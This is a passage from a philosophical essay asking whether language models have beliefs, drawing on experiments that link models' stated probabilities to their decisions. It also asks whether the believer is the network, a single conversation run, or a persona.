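The rise in entropy may not mean that the model lost track of its position either. The probes read the last three tokens before the move, when the network may already be representing its next action. A probe would then find less information about the agent's position in those tokens, even though the network can still attend to the grid in the prompt.

Other parts of the study are easier to interpret. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but moved that way anyway. That conflicts with the practical syllogism if the model wanted to get to the goal, although three cases chosen as illustrations can't show how common the failure is. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as its reasoning went on. In the decisions for which they had reports of the model's beliefs, the favoured move changed 682 times,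 but the correctness of those reports changed in only 14 of those cases. The model usually changed its preferred move without changing its reported beliefs about where things were. This needn't be a failure, since someone weighing two routes to the station does the same.

### A useful description or a kind

Smolin and Wilder's results are almost enough for an interpretationist, who attributes to a system whatever beliefs help us predict it, to attribute beliefs to the strongest models. But the results may not show that belief is a natural kind in these models, because one measure can predict many things without tracking a single underlying state. A credit score, for example, predicts late rent, unpaid loans and many other things about a person, but it summarises income, habits, luck and much else rather than measuring a single state of the person.

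Something similar might be true of *z*. When a patient is 70 and has diabetes and high blood pressure, the record gives the model reason to report a high probability, to screen and to take the bet. The model could derive each answer from the record separately, with no common state between the record and the answers. The answers would still correlate across 500 patients, and one number per patient would still predict them. In that case *z* would describe the patients as much as the model. One could check this by using one model's reports to predict another model's decisions. If this worked nearly as well as using the second model's own reports, *z* would contain little information about either model in particular.

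How much this matters depends on the account of kinds. The transfer to new wordings and new subjects is good evidence of the stable cluster that Slater requires, but none of the behavioural studies tests for the mechanism that Boyd also requires. Fodor's account requires a law. The best candidate so far is the equation with the same α and β for every wording, because it is a quantitative version of the practical syllogism. Posłajko could again reply that this is just part of what "belief" means, although the word's meaning does not imply that one number would work as well as two, or that a stated estimate would carry 90% of the information.

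We should also be careful about holding models to a standard that people don't meet. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member who objected when a speaker referred to language models' beliefs. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. The reply is fair, and Smolin and Wilder make a similar point about the framing effects that psychologists find in humans. It shows that inconsistency alone doesn't rule out belief, but it can't show that the models have beliefs. If human belief turns out to be several kinds, a resemblance to it would establish even less.

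All of these tests examine the attitude of believing and its strength, but they provide little evidence about content. The proposition stays fixed, for example *that this patient has chronic kidney disease*, and only the degree of belief varies. The experimenters also ensure that the belief and the desire match by writing "chronic kidney disease" into both the question and the payoffs. The model therefore never has to recognise the same outcome under two descriptions, which was Oedipus's difficulty.

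The existing tests would give the same results however finely we have to divide the contents of beliefs to predict what a model does. A different experiment could test how finely we have to divide them. In a game of Werewolf, the prompt could ask for the probability that Jamie is a werewolf, then offer a bet on whether the last player to speak is one, when that player is Jamie. If the model's bet didn't follow its report, it may have failed to act on its belief, or it may have failed to notice that Jamie was the last player to speak. Repeating such tests with many pairs of descriptions would show which distinctions between contents we need.

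### The model, the conversation or the persona

When we apply the practical syllogism to a person, there is rarely any doubt about who *S* is. But the same language model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, and in *Where is the Mind?* Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of several entities would have the beliefs, if there are any.

The model, meaning the trained network as an abstract function, is a poor candidate for the thing that has the beliefs, because it stays the same during a conversation while what it seems to believe changes. A particular computer is a worse candidate, because one conversation may move from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Much of the literature therefore favours the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. *Are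 LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains Chalmers's idea by comparing the virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart, which has no single machine to itself but is a real thing that keeps its contents until you check out.

A company may switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers prefers to identify the interlocutor with the thread of memory, which continues through the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think that the switch brings in a new mind, because a network stores intermediate results as it processes each token and uses them when it processes later ones. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions when it predicts the 102nd token. They use this against Jonathan Birch, who argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting mind.

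Birch could reply that the stored results depend entirely on the transcript and the weights, so a server could delete and recompute them without affecting the conversation. On this view, the links show how the network uses its past but add nothing to what the transcript and the weights already determine.

Smolin and Wilder's data on separate reasoning runs bear on this more directly. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times without committing to a number. They then sampled five probabilities from each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in answers within a case, so answers that shared a piece of reasoning were more alike than other answers about the same case. Reports from one run also usually predicted that run's decisions better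 than reports from another run did, though the latter still predicted them to some extent.

This also answers part of the worry that *z* merely describes the patient. Within one case the patient's record is the same in every run, so it can't explain why the runs differ. Something in each run's reasoning must connect its reports with its decisions. Okcu and colleagues also found that written reasoning strongly influenced the action. When they combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with that reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

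The differences between runs don't prove that there are several believers, since one doctor might also give different estimates on Monday and Tuesday after thinking along different lines. But on Tuesday she can remember what she thought on Monday, whereas two parallel runs of a model have no access to each other. If one run estimates a 40% chance of disease and another estimates 15%, only the 40% helps to explain why the first run recommended screening. For the purposes of the practical syllogism, the believer in these cases therefore seems to be the single run, and the runs' common training is more like an education that two doctors share.

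For other questions, it does no harm to attribute the belief to the model, provided it gives the same answer in every new conversation. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. The study also found that models with extra training on a narrow task often took incompatible positions from one conversation to the next, including on questions about AI safety and about themselves. Those models may have no single belief that holds across conversations.

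Personas complicate this further, because a network's behaviour can change a great deal within one conversation if a user asks it to play a part. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) summarises two more candidates for the mind, both proposed by Beckmann and Butlin. On the instance-persona view, a candidate mind is the stretch of one virtual instance during which a particular persona is active. On the model-persona view, it is all the stretches with that persona, in every conversation the same model is having. Both views require personas to be stable and clearly separated from one another inside the network. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also treats characters as having minds, on interpretationist grounds, but holds that the user helps to sustain them, as players in a game of Dungeons & Dragons together sustain its characters by keeping track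 of what each one thinks.

Smolin and Wilder's main experiments don't distinguish between these views because they never varied the persona. The same method could be used to do so, by having a model assess a patient as a cautious specialist in some conversations and as a reckless gambler in others. If the specialist's reports in one conversation predicted the specialist's decisions in another better than they predicted the gambler's, that would be some evidence for the model-persona view. The personas would have to differ in their estimates as well as their appetite for risk, since two people can agree about the odds and still bet differently.

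Whether the believer is the model or the single conversation also affects how we should interpret the failures. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that stating a number couldn't influence the choice. That was a sensible precaution if the believer is the model. But if each conversation is a separate believer, they were comparing one believer's report with another's action, and some of the mismatch they found is no stranger than Sydney expecting rain while her flatmate leaves his umbrella at home.
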